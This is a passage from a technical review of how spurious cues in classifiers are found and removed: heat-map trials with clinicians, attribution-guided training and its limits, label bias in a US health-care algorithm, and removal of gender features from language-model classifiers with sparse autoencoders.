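| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, which is compatible with a real benefit but not with one large enough to cancel the harm.

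This was a harder test than the dog-breed study in one respect, because the clinicians had to diagnose a patient and judging the model was only a means to that end. A rule about age becomes apparent only across many patients, and each clinician saw just three predictions from biased models. In a single case, they could still have noticed that the highlighted area lay outside the lungs. Jabbour's own explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what the map shows and what it means, which is hard to do while making a diagnosis. The University of Michigan points out that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers for transparency so that clinicians can review a model's reasoning.

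The trial used written cases rather than real patients. On a ward, clinicians could have examined the patient again or asked a colleague, but they would also have been interrupted more often, so they might not have done better.

Even when the model is not deliberately biased, maps may help people little beyond what its predictions do. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The gain from adding maps was not significant, and because the three conditions followed one another, some of it could come from looking at the scans again. This experiment didn't test whether the surgeons could spot a wrong cue. The bird trial came closer to testing that, and people in it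 accepted almost half of the wrong predictions that stayed the same after they redirected the model.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

These methods work best for a cue that reviewers already have in mind. To find other cues, reviewers can search the training data for candidates before looking at any model. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) do this in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, using a network that compresses each image into 10 or 32 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They train the network to make each number represent a separate property, such as colour or size.

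The software then looks for the numbers whose values differ most between classes. For each, it produces a row of pictures in which only that number changes, to show a person what it controls. In a set of lemon photographs, one number controlled the zoom. Close-ups were associated with "bad quality" and distant shots with "good quality", a proxy that the team believes nobody had reported before. In a collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the leading number encoded the patient's position.

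In all six datasets examined, the proxy was among the three most predictive numbers, so a reviewer would have had only a few rows of pictures to check. On a set of portraits, the method revealed gender as a proxy. Heat maps of an ordinary classifier had highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, which all seem like sensible regions for a model to use.

Müller and colleagues insist that a person has to make the final decision, because statistics alone can't show whether zoom is relevant to the quality of a lemon. But they didn't test the method on judges who were new to the data, and several of the six proxies were already well known. The statistics also can't always separate a proxy from relevant features. In the COVID-19 X-rays, for example, the patient's position changed together with the appearance of the lungs. The method examines only the data, so it can't show whether a particular classifier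 uses the proxy it finds.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, start from a model's mistake instead. They added a red square to the training images of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep for cows when the square was missing. A Grad-CAM map of one such mistake highlighted the sheep, as one would expect, because the map can't highlight a square that isn't in the test image.

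Their method looks for the cue in the training images. For the misclassified sheep and each training image, it computes how the network's parameters should change to reduce the loss on that image. If the two changes point in similar directions, the training image has a strong influence on that prediction. The method then measures how much this similarity depends on each pixel of the training image. In the sheep example, the resulting map highlighted the red square. As the team added the square to a larger share of the training images of sheep, its importance in the maps rose and accuracy on sheep fell.

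This partly solves the problem of unknown cues, since the reviewer needs only a wrong prediction, its correct label and access to the training data. But if every test image of a sheep also had the square, there would be no such mistake to start from. Bacha and George also didn't ask reviewers to use the maps, so people might overlook the square or, as with SmoothGrad, see it and still approve the model.

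### Adding or removing the cue

A reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test this more directly by computing the spurious score than by looking at another map. Anyone with the model and an image editor can compute the score.

The engineer doesn't need many films when the case is clear. Suppose she takes 20 and calls the model faulty if it switches on at least 10. The test would wrongly flag a model that switches 10% of the time less than once in 10,000 tries. The chance of missing a model that switches 85% of the time is also below one in 10,000. The test also gives a number with an obvious meaning, whereas two people can disagree about whether the corner of the same heat map is bright enough to worry about.

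The test also works for the blur, which none of the maps exposed. The comparison slightly favours the test, because Adebayo and colleagues used the score to decide which models were faulty. Still, the score measures the behaviour that would harm a patient, which a map only estimates.

Adding the cue and removing it test different things. If pasting the tag onto other films changes the model's prediction to pre-puberty, the tag is enough to produce that prediction. If covering the tag on real pre-puberty films changes the prediction, the model needs the tag. As with the counterexamples described earlier, a classifier may work without the tag and still make errors when it is added, so it makes sense to try both edits. The edits should also look natural. A black rectangle over the tag is absent from the training films and may itself change the prediction. A control edit of the same size elsewhere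 on the film would help rule this out.

Maps can still suggest what to test, but only if the reviewer already has some knowledge. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the reviewer has to compute them for images that contain the cue and for the class associated with it. Maps of post-puberty or untagged films are unlikely to reveal the tag. The reviewer also needs to know enough about hands to recognize that a highlighted tag doesn't belong there, and enough about the hospital to explain why only some films have it.

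An edit tests only whether the model relies on the cue that the reviewer changed. Some cues are also hard to edit, such as a patient's sex or the many small traces that identify a scanner. For these, it is better to test the model on films from a hospital that supplied no training data, because nobody has to name the cue first. The pneumonia network scored lower at a third hospital system, which was a clear warning, although finding the cause took further work.

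## Why does guidance miss a proxy buried inside the model?

Guidance misses a buried proxy because it restricts only where a model gets its information, not how the model uses it. A radiologist who outlines the bones on a hand X-ray rules out the tag in the corner, but the model can still use a misleading cue in the bones themselves, or background that the network has already blended into its representation of the bones. The outline also can't correct a wrong label. Training may even make the attribution map match the outline by changing the map more than the model. In all these cases the map looks right, so checking only the map won't reveal the problem.

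### A proxy on the approved object

Suppose a classifier separates two species of bird by the shape of the body and the texture of the plumage. Its output is

*y* = *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*t*,

where *s* is a score for shape and *t* a score for texture. The network computes both from pixels on the bird, and a positive output means species A. Someone outlines the bird in every training photograph, and training penalises gradients outside the outline, as in the method of Ross and colleagues. For a pixel *x*ᵢ the gradient is

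∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ = *w*₁ ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ + *w*₂ ∂*t*/∂*x*ᵢ.

Outside the bird both derivatives are zero, so the penalty is zero whatever the weights are, and raising λ doesn't change that. The energy loss for boxes has the same problem. All the attribution lies on the bird, so the loss is at its minimum of −1 whether the model uses only shape, only texture or any positive mixture of the two.

The task loss may not determine whether the model relies on shape or texture either. Suppose *s* = *t* = 1 for every training bird of species A and *s* = *t* = −1 for every training bird of species B. The output is *w*₁ + *w*₂ for species A and −(*w*₁ + *w*₂) for species B, so cross-entropy depends only on the sum of the weights. The pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) therefore have the same loss on every training photograph. But for a bird with the shape of species A and the texture of species B (*s* = 1, *t*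 = −1), the three models output 1, 0 and −1, respectively.

The pair of weights that training reaches still depends on details that nobody chose for the bird task. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes each in proportion to the size of its score. Suppose the texture score is three times as large as the shape score on every training bird. Then *w*₂ grows three times as fast as *w*₁, and the texture term *w*₂*t* ends up nine times as large as the shape term *w*₁*s*. Texture supplies 90% of the output, but the attribution map still lies entirely on the bird.

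This example is an argument, but experiments with planted cues have found the same problem. The gradient penalty did not help on the coloured digits described earlier, where the misleading colour was on the digit itself. People reviewing heat maps face the same problem, as the portraits examined by Müller and colleagues show. Their heat maps did reveal a proxy in the lemon photographs, where the network used the background to recognise good lemons. On the portraits, the maps highlighted only sensible parts of the face, but gender shows in those same parts, so maps that display only location could not reveal whether the network was using it.

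Finer marks, such as the thin outlines Yang and colleagues used for those digits, help when the two cues occupy different pixels. But the person drawing them has to know beforehand that texture is the problem.

Even without a proxy, a model may use only a small part of what the outline contains. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a swan that a model recognises only by one feature, such as the head, although the neck and wings would also identify it. The method finds the regions whose removal moves the prediction towards a similar species, fills them with blurred or averaged content, and trains the model on the altered copies under the original label. Without any human marks, this raised one model's accuracy by 5.70% on ImageNet and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, a shifted version of it. The training makes a model use more of the swan, but filling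 a region removes its shape and texture together, so the method can't be relied on to separate the two.

### Background that earlier layers have mixed in

Each layer of a transformer mixes information between patches, so by the second layer the token at the bird's position (the network's description of that patch) no longer describes only the bird. Vision transformers also have an extra class token, which contains nothing from the image at first. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) explains that this token gathers information relevant to the task from all the patches.

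Suppose that in layer one the bird patch takes 40% of its content from itself and 60% from the background. In layer two the class token gives all its attention to the bird patch. The attention map for layer two is then 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and its divergence from a perfect human map is zero. To find out what the class token actually received, multiply the weights of the two layers:

bird: 1 × 0.4 = 0.4
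background: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

The map is perfect, and 60% of the content behind the answer comes from the background.

This leaves out the skip connection, through which each layer adds its result to what the token already held. A common way to allow for it is attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes. Rollout averages each layer's table of attention weights *A* with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for a token keeping its own content:

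*Â* = 0.5*A* + 0.5*I*.

It then multiplies these tables across the layers. In the example, the bird patch now keeps 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 of its own content after layer one, and the background's share falls to 0.3. If every layer repeats this exchange and the background patches take nothing from the bird, the bird's share is 0.7 raised to the number of layers, or 0.49 after two and 0.24 after four. Guidance that acts on a late layer, such as GazeAct's gaze training for robots, therefore steers attention towards patches whose content is already mixed.

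Rollout is only an approximation, because a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the length of the vector it passes on. A large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) cites earlier work finding that frequent words in text models tended to have large weights but short vectors.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated the mixing in a text model and found that after the first layer, a word's own input accounted for a median of only 30.6% of its representation. The word was still the largest single contributor at its own position in the first three layers, so its identity was not lost. By that measure, the 60% in the example is not extreme, although a figure for words need not hold for image patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that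 in several modern image models, a few outlier tokens dominate the attention maps and obscure the meaningful regions. It recommends treating such maps as qualitative pictures rather than measurements.

The clearest evidence for images comes from Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. They used the constructed bird photographs described earlier, with the true outline of each bird as a mask. They applied the mask either to the network's late features, after the layers had mixed the patches, or to the input, so the network never received the background. Although both masks marked the bird exactly, accuracy on the hardest combinations of bird and background was 84.0% with the late mask and 97.2% with the early one, which means the late mask left nearly six times as many errors.

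Their own system, iFAM, doesn't need human outlines. One network takes the whole photograph and selects patches, and a second classifies the image from those patches alone. Ordinary attention weights never quite reach zero, so a little information from the excluded patches would still get through. To block it, the software adds minus infinity to the attention score of every pair that involves an excluded patch, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. iFAM scored 97.0% on the same test, almost as high as with the true outlines.

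Early masking has limits too, because it leaves any misleading texture on the bird in place. A network that picks patches may also encode the class in the pattern of patches it picks. Aniraj and colleagues cite earlier systems with this fault and try to avoid it by adding losses that favour consistent object parts.

A penalty on input gradients, unlike one on attention weights, accounts for the mixing. The derivative with respect to a background pixel covers every path through the network, including the one through the bird patch, and in the example it would not be zero. Grad-CAM lacks this advantage because it uses a late layer, where one position can already contain information from most of the image. But none of these studies has shown that guided training makes a network move background information into the approved patches. The idea is untested but plausible, because doing so would reduce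 the task loss if the background predicts the label, and a loss on a late layer does nothing to prevent it.

### Maps that change more than the model

Even an input-gradient penalty can improve a map without improving the model. Suppose the hospital's tag adds tanh(*kb*) to the score for pre-puberty. Here *b* is the tag's brightness, from 0 for no tag to 1 for a normal one, and *k* is a trainable parameter. At normal brightness, the gradient with respect to *b* is *k*(1 − tanh²*k*).

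| *k* | Gradient at the tag | Effect of removing the tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |

Training would eliminate almost the entire penalty by raising *k* from 1 to 5, and the model would depend on the tag slightly more than before. At *k* = 5, the curve is so steep near zero that it is flat by the time the tag reaches normal brightness.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether guidance changes models or mainly their maps. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to recognise ten types of clothing. They planted one of three proxies in the images: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The proxy matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, but in only 10% of the main test images, which is chance for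 ten classes.

Each of the four objectives of VisFIS, the method of Ying and colleagues, was tried separately. Two alter the training images and two constrain the gradient map.

| Objective | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The classification error on a copy that shows only the clothing |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident answers on a copy with the clothing covered |
| Invariance | The share of attribution that falls outside the clothing |
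| Alignment | One minus the cosine similarity between the map and the outline |

Each training set had 20,000 images, and each test set had 5,000. The team used a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a vision transformer, and trained every guided version from five random starts and the unguided one from ten. Without guidance, the transformer did better than ResNet18 and had less to gain, but the paper reports the same overall pattern for both. These are the ResNet18 results when the cue no longer matched the clothing.

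| Objective | Square | Background | Colour cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clearest gains in accuracy | Clear gains when the cue was strong | Weaker and less regular gains |
| Uncertainty | Rarely helped | Rarely helped | Rarely helped |
| Invariance and Alignment | Small, inconsistent gains | Small, inconsistent gains | Small gains, but closer to those of Sufficiency |
| All four together | Gains in some settings | Less reliance on the cue, but not always the largest gains | Less reliable changes |

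Altering the images raised average accuracy across settings by up to 4.8 percentage points, while constraining the map raised it by at most 1.6. Guidance brought no noteworthy improvement without a planted cue, and little with a weak one. For these results the team tried five guidance weights and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the random-cue test, though they mention tuning on validation images in an appendix. Choosing the best of five weights on the test set slightly inflates the accuracy of every objective, and could account for part of a gain as small as 1.6 points.

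The team also measured reliance directly. They showed each model images with only the clothing and images with only the cue, and took the difference in accuracy:

preference for the clothing = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on the cue alone.

Unguided models trained with the square were more accurate on the square alone than on the clothing alone, at all three strengths of the cue. With backgrounds and colour casts, this happened mainly when the cue was strong. Sufficiency moved the models towards the clothing most reliably, with the square and the strong backgrounds. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on the cue alone, but it often reduced accuracy on the clothing alone as well, so this was little improvement. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

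The maps show nearly the opposite ranking. Invariance and Alignment improved them most, raising the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency improved them only modestly. The gains were greatest for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the kinds of map most closely related to the one used in training. They were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP (which likewise hides pieces of the image and fits a simple model to the results), and a method that covers one square patch at a time. These three measure what happens when part of the image disappears, so they are closer to what a user would care about.

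Friedrich and colleagues saw a similar disagreement between maps on skin photographs, where LIME maps still highlighted the coloured patch after Grad-CAM maps had stopped. For text classifiers, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) argues that a change in the guided map is necessary but not sufficient evidence of success. If maps from other methods don't also change, training may have reduced the guidance loss without making the model rely more on the words people marked.

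Part of the gap may arise because both map losses first rescale the map so that its values add up to one. Suppose the gradients add up to 2 on the clothing and 2 outside it, so half the attribution is in the wrong place. If training raises the total on the clothing to 18 and leaves the total outside it at 2, only 10% is in the wrong place, but a small change to the cue affects the output as much as before. Dembinsky and colleagues don't test this explanation.

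They did test whether the maps were faithful, by erasing pixels in the order that each map ranked them. If the map is right, erasing the top-ranked pixels first should soon change the prediction, while erasing the lowest-ranked first should leave it alone for longer. Their score is

Σᵢ (*L*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ) × ((*n* − *i* + 1)/*n*)³,

where *n* is the number of erasing steps. *M*ᵢ is 1 if the prediction survives step *i* with the top-ranked pixels erased first and 0 if it doesn't, and *L*ᵢ is the same for the lowest-ranked first. The cubed factor gives early steps the most weight.

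Improving a model did not reliably make its maps more faithful. With the strongest background cue, Sufficiency improved accuracy and shifted reliance to the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six kinds of map. With the strongest square, the combined objectives improved accuracy, reliance and the look of the maps, but the score fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps had moved further towards the clothing than the model had. An unguided model's map can score well because it correctly highlights the square the model is using, so a high score isn't evidence of a sound model.

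Sufficiency probably works better because it changes what the task loss rewards. A model that depends on the square makes mistakes on copies without it and has to learn something about clothing to correct those mistakes. But the original images stay in the training set, as with the counterexamples described earlier, so the model can still use the square when it is present. A colour cast also covers the clothing, so keeping only the clothing doesn't remove the cast.

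These results come from artificial images with exact, software-drawn outlines, and training used only one kind of map. Dembinsky and colleagues don't treat them as a case against map guidance in general. They point to work on cracks in materials, where guidance was useful with a target map based on the physical stress around the crack tip. Such a target contains more than an outline because it reflects what causes the feature the model has to find.

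### A proxy in the label

Guidance about the input cannot correct a label that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a clerk had filled in the bone stage for each hand X-ray from the child's date of birth. A classifier that looked only at the bones would learn to estimate the child's age from them, and would be wrong about every child whose bones develop early or late. Maps of where it looked would correctly show the bones, and its test results would also look faultless because the same clerk had supplied the test labels.

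The best-documented case involves insurance data rather than images. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for extra-care programmes. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the following year. The developers left race out of the inputs, which came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs.

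Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients were sicker at the same score because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, with a difference of $1,801 per year for the same number of chronic conditions.

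A simple equation shows why leaving out race didn't help. Write

cost = need − shortfall,

where the shortfall is care that a patient needs but doesn't get, because of distance, distrust or a doctor's prejudice, for example. The best possible prediction of cost is the expected need minus the expected shortfall. Anything in the claims that helps to predict the shortfall, such as few visits to specialists, makes the prediction of cost better and the prediction of need worse. A more accurate model would only have subtracted the shortfall more precisely.

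The algorithm passed ordinary checks because it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

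The team then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

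Avoidable cost is the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The three models captured fairly similar shares of cost and illness, so none would have looked like a failure. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training procedure the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

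Human judgment had done much less. Doctors saw information from the records of every patient above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection at the same scores would have given 18.3%, but the difference was far from significant (*P* = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors reviewed patients one by one, but a mistake in the label shows only when someone compares groups.

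### What would expose each fault

The evidence for the four faults is uneven. Only the faulty label comes from a system that was already in use.

| Fault | Test that would expose it | What the case rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy on the approved object | Images in which the two cues disagree | Argument, supported by planted colours |
| Background mixed in early | New background at the input, same object | Measured mixing and masking, but only argument that guided training exploits it |
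| Map changed more than the model | Object alone and cue alone, plus a map that training didn't use | Controlled experiments with planted cues |
| Proxy in the label | A second measure of the target, compared across groups | Records of real patients |

To test whether the bird classifier relies on texture, reviewers can put the texture of one species on the shape of the other and count how often the predicted label matches each. Someone has to suspect texture before running this test, and some cues are hard to recognise even when people suspect them, as the reviewers' trouble with blur showed. If a cue can't be edited in the image, reviewers may have to look for it among the network's internal features.

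Early mixing is easier to find because nobody has to name the cue. The tester keeps the bird, replaces the background and runs the whole network again. If the answer changes while the late attention map stays on the bird, the background is affecting it by another route. The tester should make the swap before the first layer, since blanking out patches later leaves their content in the other patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* measures influence in a similar way, by discarding tokens and recording the effect on the prediction. The tester should try several backgrounds, in case one looks unnatural.

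Once a map has been used in training, it is no longer independent evidence of what the model relies on. Testing the model on the object alone and on the cue alone is a better check because training hasn't optimised the result, although cut-out objects on a plain background don't resemble the images the model will be used on. If the cue can't be isolated, a map from an unrelated method is a reasonable second choice.

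None of these tests would have caught the fault in the health algorithm. Editing a patient's diagnoses would have shown that the prediction responded to illness, as it should. Researchers exposed the fault with a second label, the number of chronic conditions, which they could compute from records the hospital already had. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a measure called AEquity to the same problem, comparing candidate labels by how well a model can learn them for each group. It reports that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to pick out the least biased of the three labels. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study which inputs a model should have when its label is only a stand-in for need. Both approaches depend on someone having recorded a better measure of the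 target for at least some people. If the clerk's stages are the only ones on file, a radiologist has to grade a sample of the films again.

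## Can reviewers remove proxies from a model's internal features?

Researchers have removed a proxy from inside a small language model without any labelled examples in which the proxy was wrong. A classifier built on the model told professors from nurses mainly by gender. The researchers judged its most influential internal features one by one and switched off 55 of them. The classifier's accuracy then rose from 61.9% to 88.5% on biographies where gender no longer predicted the profession. With two larger models, switching features off helped much less until researchers also retrained the classifier. All these results come from laboratory tests, and many later studies replace the human judge with labels or a language model.

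### From regions to features

A reviewer who outlines a bird can't separate its shape from its texture, but the network may represent them as separate quantities. In the earlier example of a classifier that used both, setting the texture score *t* to zero would leave only shape. The difficulty is finding *t* among the network's activations.

Switching off single neurons rarely works, because one neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Suppose two neurons store profession along the direction (1, 0) and gender along (0.6, 0.8). For a biography with 2 units of profession and 5 of gender, the activations are 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Subtracting the gender part leaves (2, 0), the profession part. Switching off the second neuron instead leaves (5, 0), and 3 of those 5 units still come from gender.

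A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions. It rewrites an activation *x* as

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + ε,

where *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, *b* is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the *f*ᵢ, so only a small share of the features is active at once. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for. People work out afterwards what a feature means from the texts that activate it. To remove feature *j*, they set *f*ⱼ to zero and leave everything else alone, including ε.

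### Judging 67 features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this idea in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on the same collection of biographies used in PASTA's tests. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

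The team first trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose own parameters stayed fixed. They then looked for the features that drove the classifier. They had trained autoencoders for 19 places in the model, each with 32,768 features, which makes about 620,000 features in all. For each feature, they estimated the effect

*m*(*x* with *f*ⱼ = 0) − *m*(*x*),

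where *m* is the classifier's loss on a training biography. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so they estimated it from gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. Only 67 features had an effect above their threshold.

Next, the researchers themselves judged each of the 67 features. They looked at the texts that activated the feature most and at the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the task and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same one-sided biographies.

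The table gives results on the balanced test set in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50 is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
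| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns let us calculate accuracy separately for people who fitted the pattern and those who didn't. For male professors and female nurses, an answer that matches the profession also matches the gender, while for female professors and male nurses it can match only one. The original classifier must therefore have classified 99% of the people who fitted the pattern correctly, but only 25% of those who didn't. After the removal, it was correct for about 93% of the first group and 85% of the second.

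After retraining, the classifier matched one trained on balanced data. Every nurse in the training biographies is still a woman, so if gender had been easy to detect from the remaining activations, the classifier would have learned to use it again. Instead, the gender figure fell from 54.0% to 52.0%, which suggests that little usable gender information was left.

Removing neurons worked much less well. Marks and colleagues also planned to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used gender labels to choose which neurons to remove, the answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time. In a separate test, people rated how interpretable features and neurons were from 0 to 100. The most influential features in the biography task averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. The raters came from an online channel for machine-learning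 researchers interested in AI safety, so ordinary reviewers might find the features harder to understand.

### The comparison with gender labels

The fourth row of the table shows a benchmark that Marks and colleagues call the feature skyline. Software removed the 55 of the 67 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. Measuring those contributions requires biographies of female professors and male nurses, labelled by gender. The human judges had none of these, yet removing the features they chose gave the same profession accuracy and nearly the same gender accuracy.

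This is the most important result in the experiment because the missing data often can't be obtained. The hospital in the hand X-ray example has no films on which the tag and the bones point to different answers. Most other ways of removing a proxy need such examples, but SHIFT used the judges' understanding of the task instead.

However, the match is weaker evidence that the judgements were good than it seems. Removing 55 of 67 features leaves only 12, so any two selections share at least 43 removals, and the human and label-based choices were bound to overlap heavily. The team didn't compare the results with removing 55 features at random, which would have been a natural control. The judges also knew that the training set was built around gender, because they had built it. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the proxy in advance, which is an advantage over review methods that work only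 for a suspected cue, but reviewers who didn't know about the gender problem would have tested that advantage better.

SHIFT's advantage over the skyline in the worst group, 76.0% against 62.9%, is also doubtful. The skyline's two averages imply an accuracy of 84.2% on people who didn't fit the pattern. With two groups of equal size, accuracy in each must be at least 68.4%. The reported 62.9% is lower, so at least one of the skyline's figures must be wrong or come from a different sample.

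### Larger language models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography test with two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which finds influential features without estimating the effect of removing each one. It fits a sparse regression that predicts the profession from the features *z* of a single layer:

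minimise over *A*: loss(*y*, *A*·*z*) + λ Σ |*A*ⱼ|.

The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, and the features with the largest remaining coefficients are the ones worth judging. The researchers then picked out the gender-related features by hand and removed them.

The table gives profession accuracy on balanced biographies in per cent.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
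| Original | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| 20 task words | 83.3 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

On Pythia-70M, removing features with SHIFT closed 86% of the gap between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data. On the Gemma models, it closed only 13% and 25%, and most of the improvement came from retraining. But retraining alone was unlikely to succeed, since the original classifiers had learned from the same biographies. Removing the features made gender hard for the classifier to use, and retraining then taught it to use the remaining information.

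The classifier on Gemma-2-2B no longer followed gender after SHIFT (51.6%), so the low accuracy has another cause. If Yin and colleagues computed that figure as the 2024 paper did, the classifier correctly classified 98.7% of one mismatched group and 43.7% of the other, so it must have leaned heavily towards one profession. Zeroing features that had always pushed scores in the same direction could cause this, and retraining would correct it by shifting the boundary between the two professions. In practice, retraining therefore seems a necessary part of the method on these models.

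The row for 20 task words raises the question of whether judging features is worth the effort. In this method, a person lists words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and a classifier receives only how close a biography's representation is to each word. It came within about four points of retrained SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B and within 1.3 points on Gemma-2-9B, without anyone inspecting features. The comparison favours the word list, because everyone knows which words go with nursing. Listing words would be harder for a task where people can recognise the relevant evidence but can't name it.

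CircuitLasso's main benefit is speed. It took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT, but these times exclude the manual judging. SHIFT's judges decided whether a feature was relevant to the profession, while CircuitLasso's decided whether it was related to gender. The second question is narrower and easier, but reviewers can ask it only if they already know what the proxy is.

### Judging neurons in image classifiers

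Neurons in the last layers of some image networks are easier to interpret than those in Pythia, so reviewers can judge them without an autoencoder. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) did this with a "robust" ResNet-50, one whose training included images altered to fool it. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to features that people can recognise.

They studied 232 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet and the five most important neurons for each class, which made 1,160 class-neuron pairs. A neuron's importance was its average activation on images that the network assigned to the class, multiplied by its weight in the class score. For each pair, five paid workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heat maps of the active region, and versions of the images altered to activate the neuron more. The workers also saw a definition and examples of the class, then said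 whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

By majority vote, the workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neural features (about 14%) spurious, and 93 of the classes had at least one. Fingers, for instance, were a spurious feature for the class "band aid". The 14% is not an estimate of how common proxies are in ImageNet models, because Singla and Feizi chose classes with especially high or low accuracy and examined only five of 2,048 neurons for each.

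The researchers used these judgements to test other models, not to remove features. The neurons' activation maps marked the spurious regions in thousands of further images, and the researchers added noise to those regions. For the class "drake", noise on the spurious regions lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the duck itself lowered it by less than 5%. This test works like the edit tests described earlier, except that here the workers had first found the cue.

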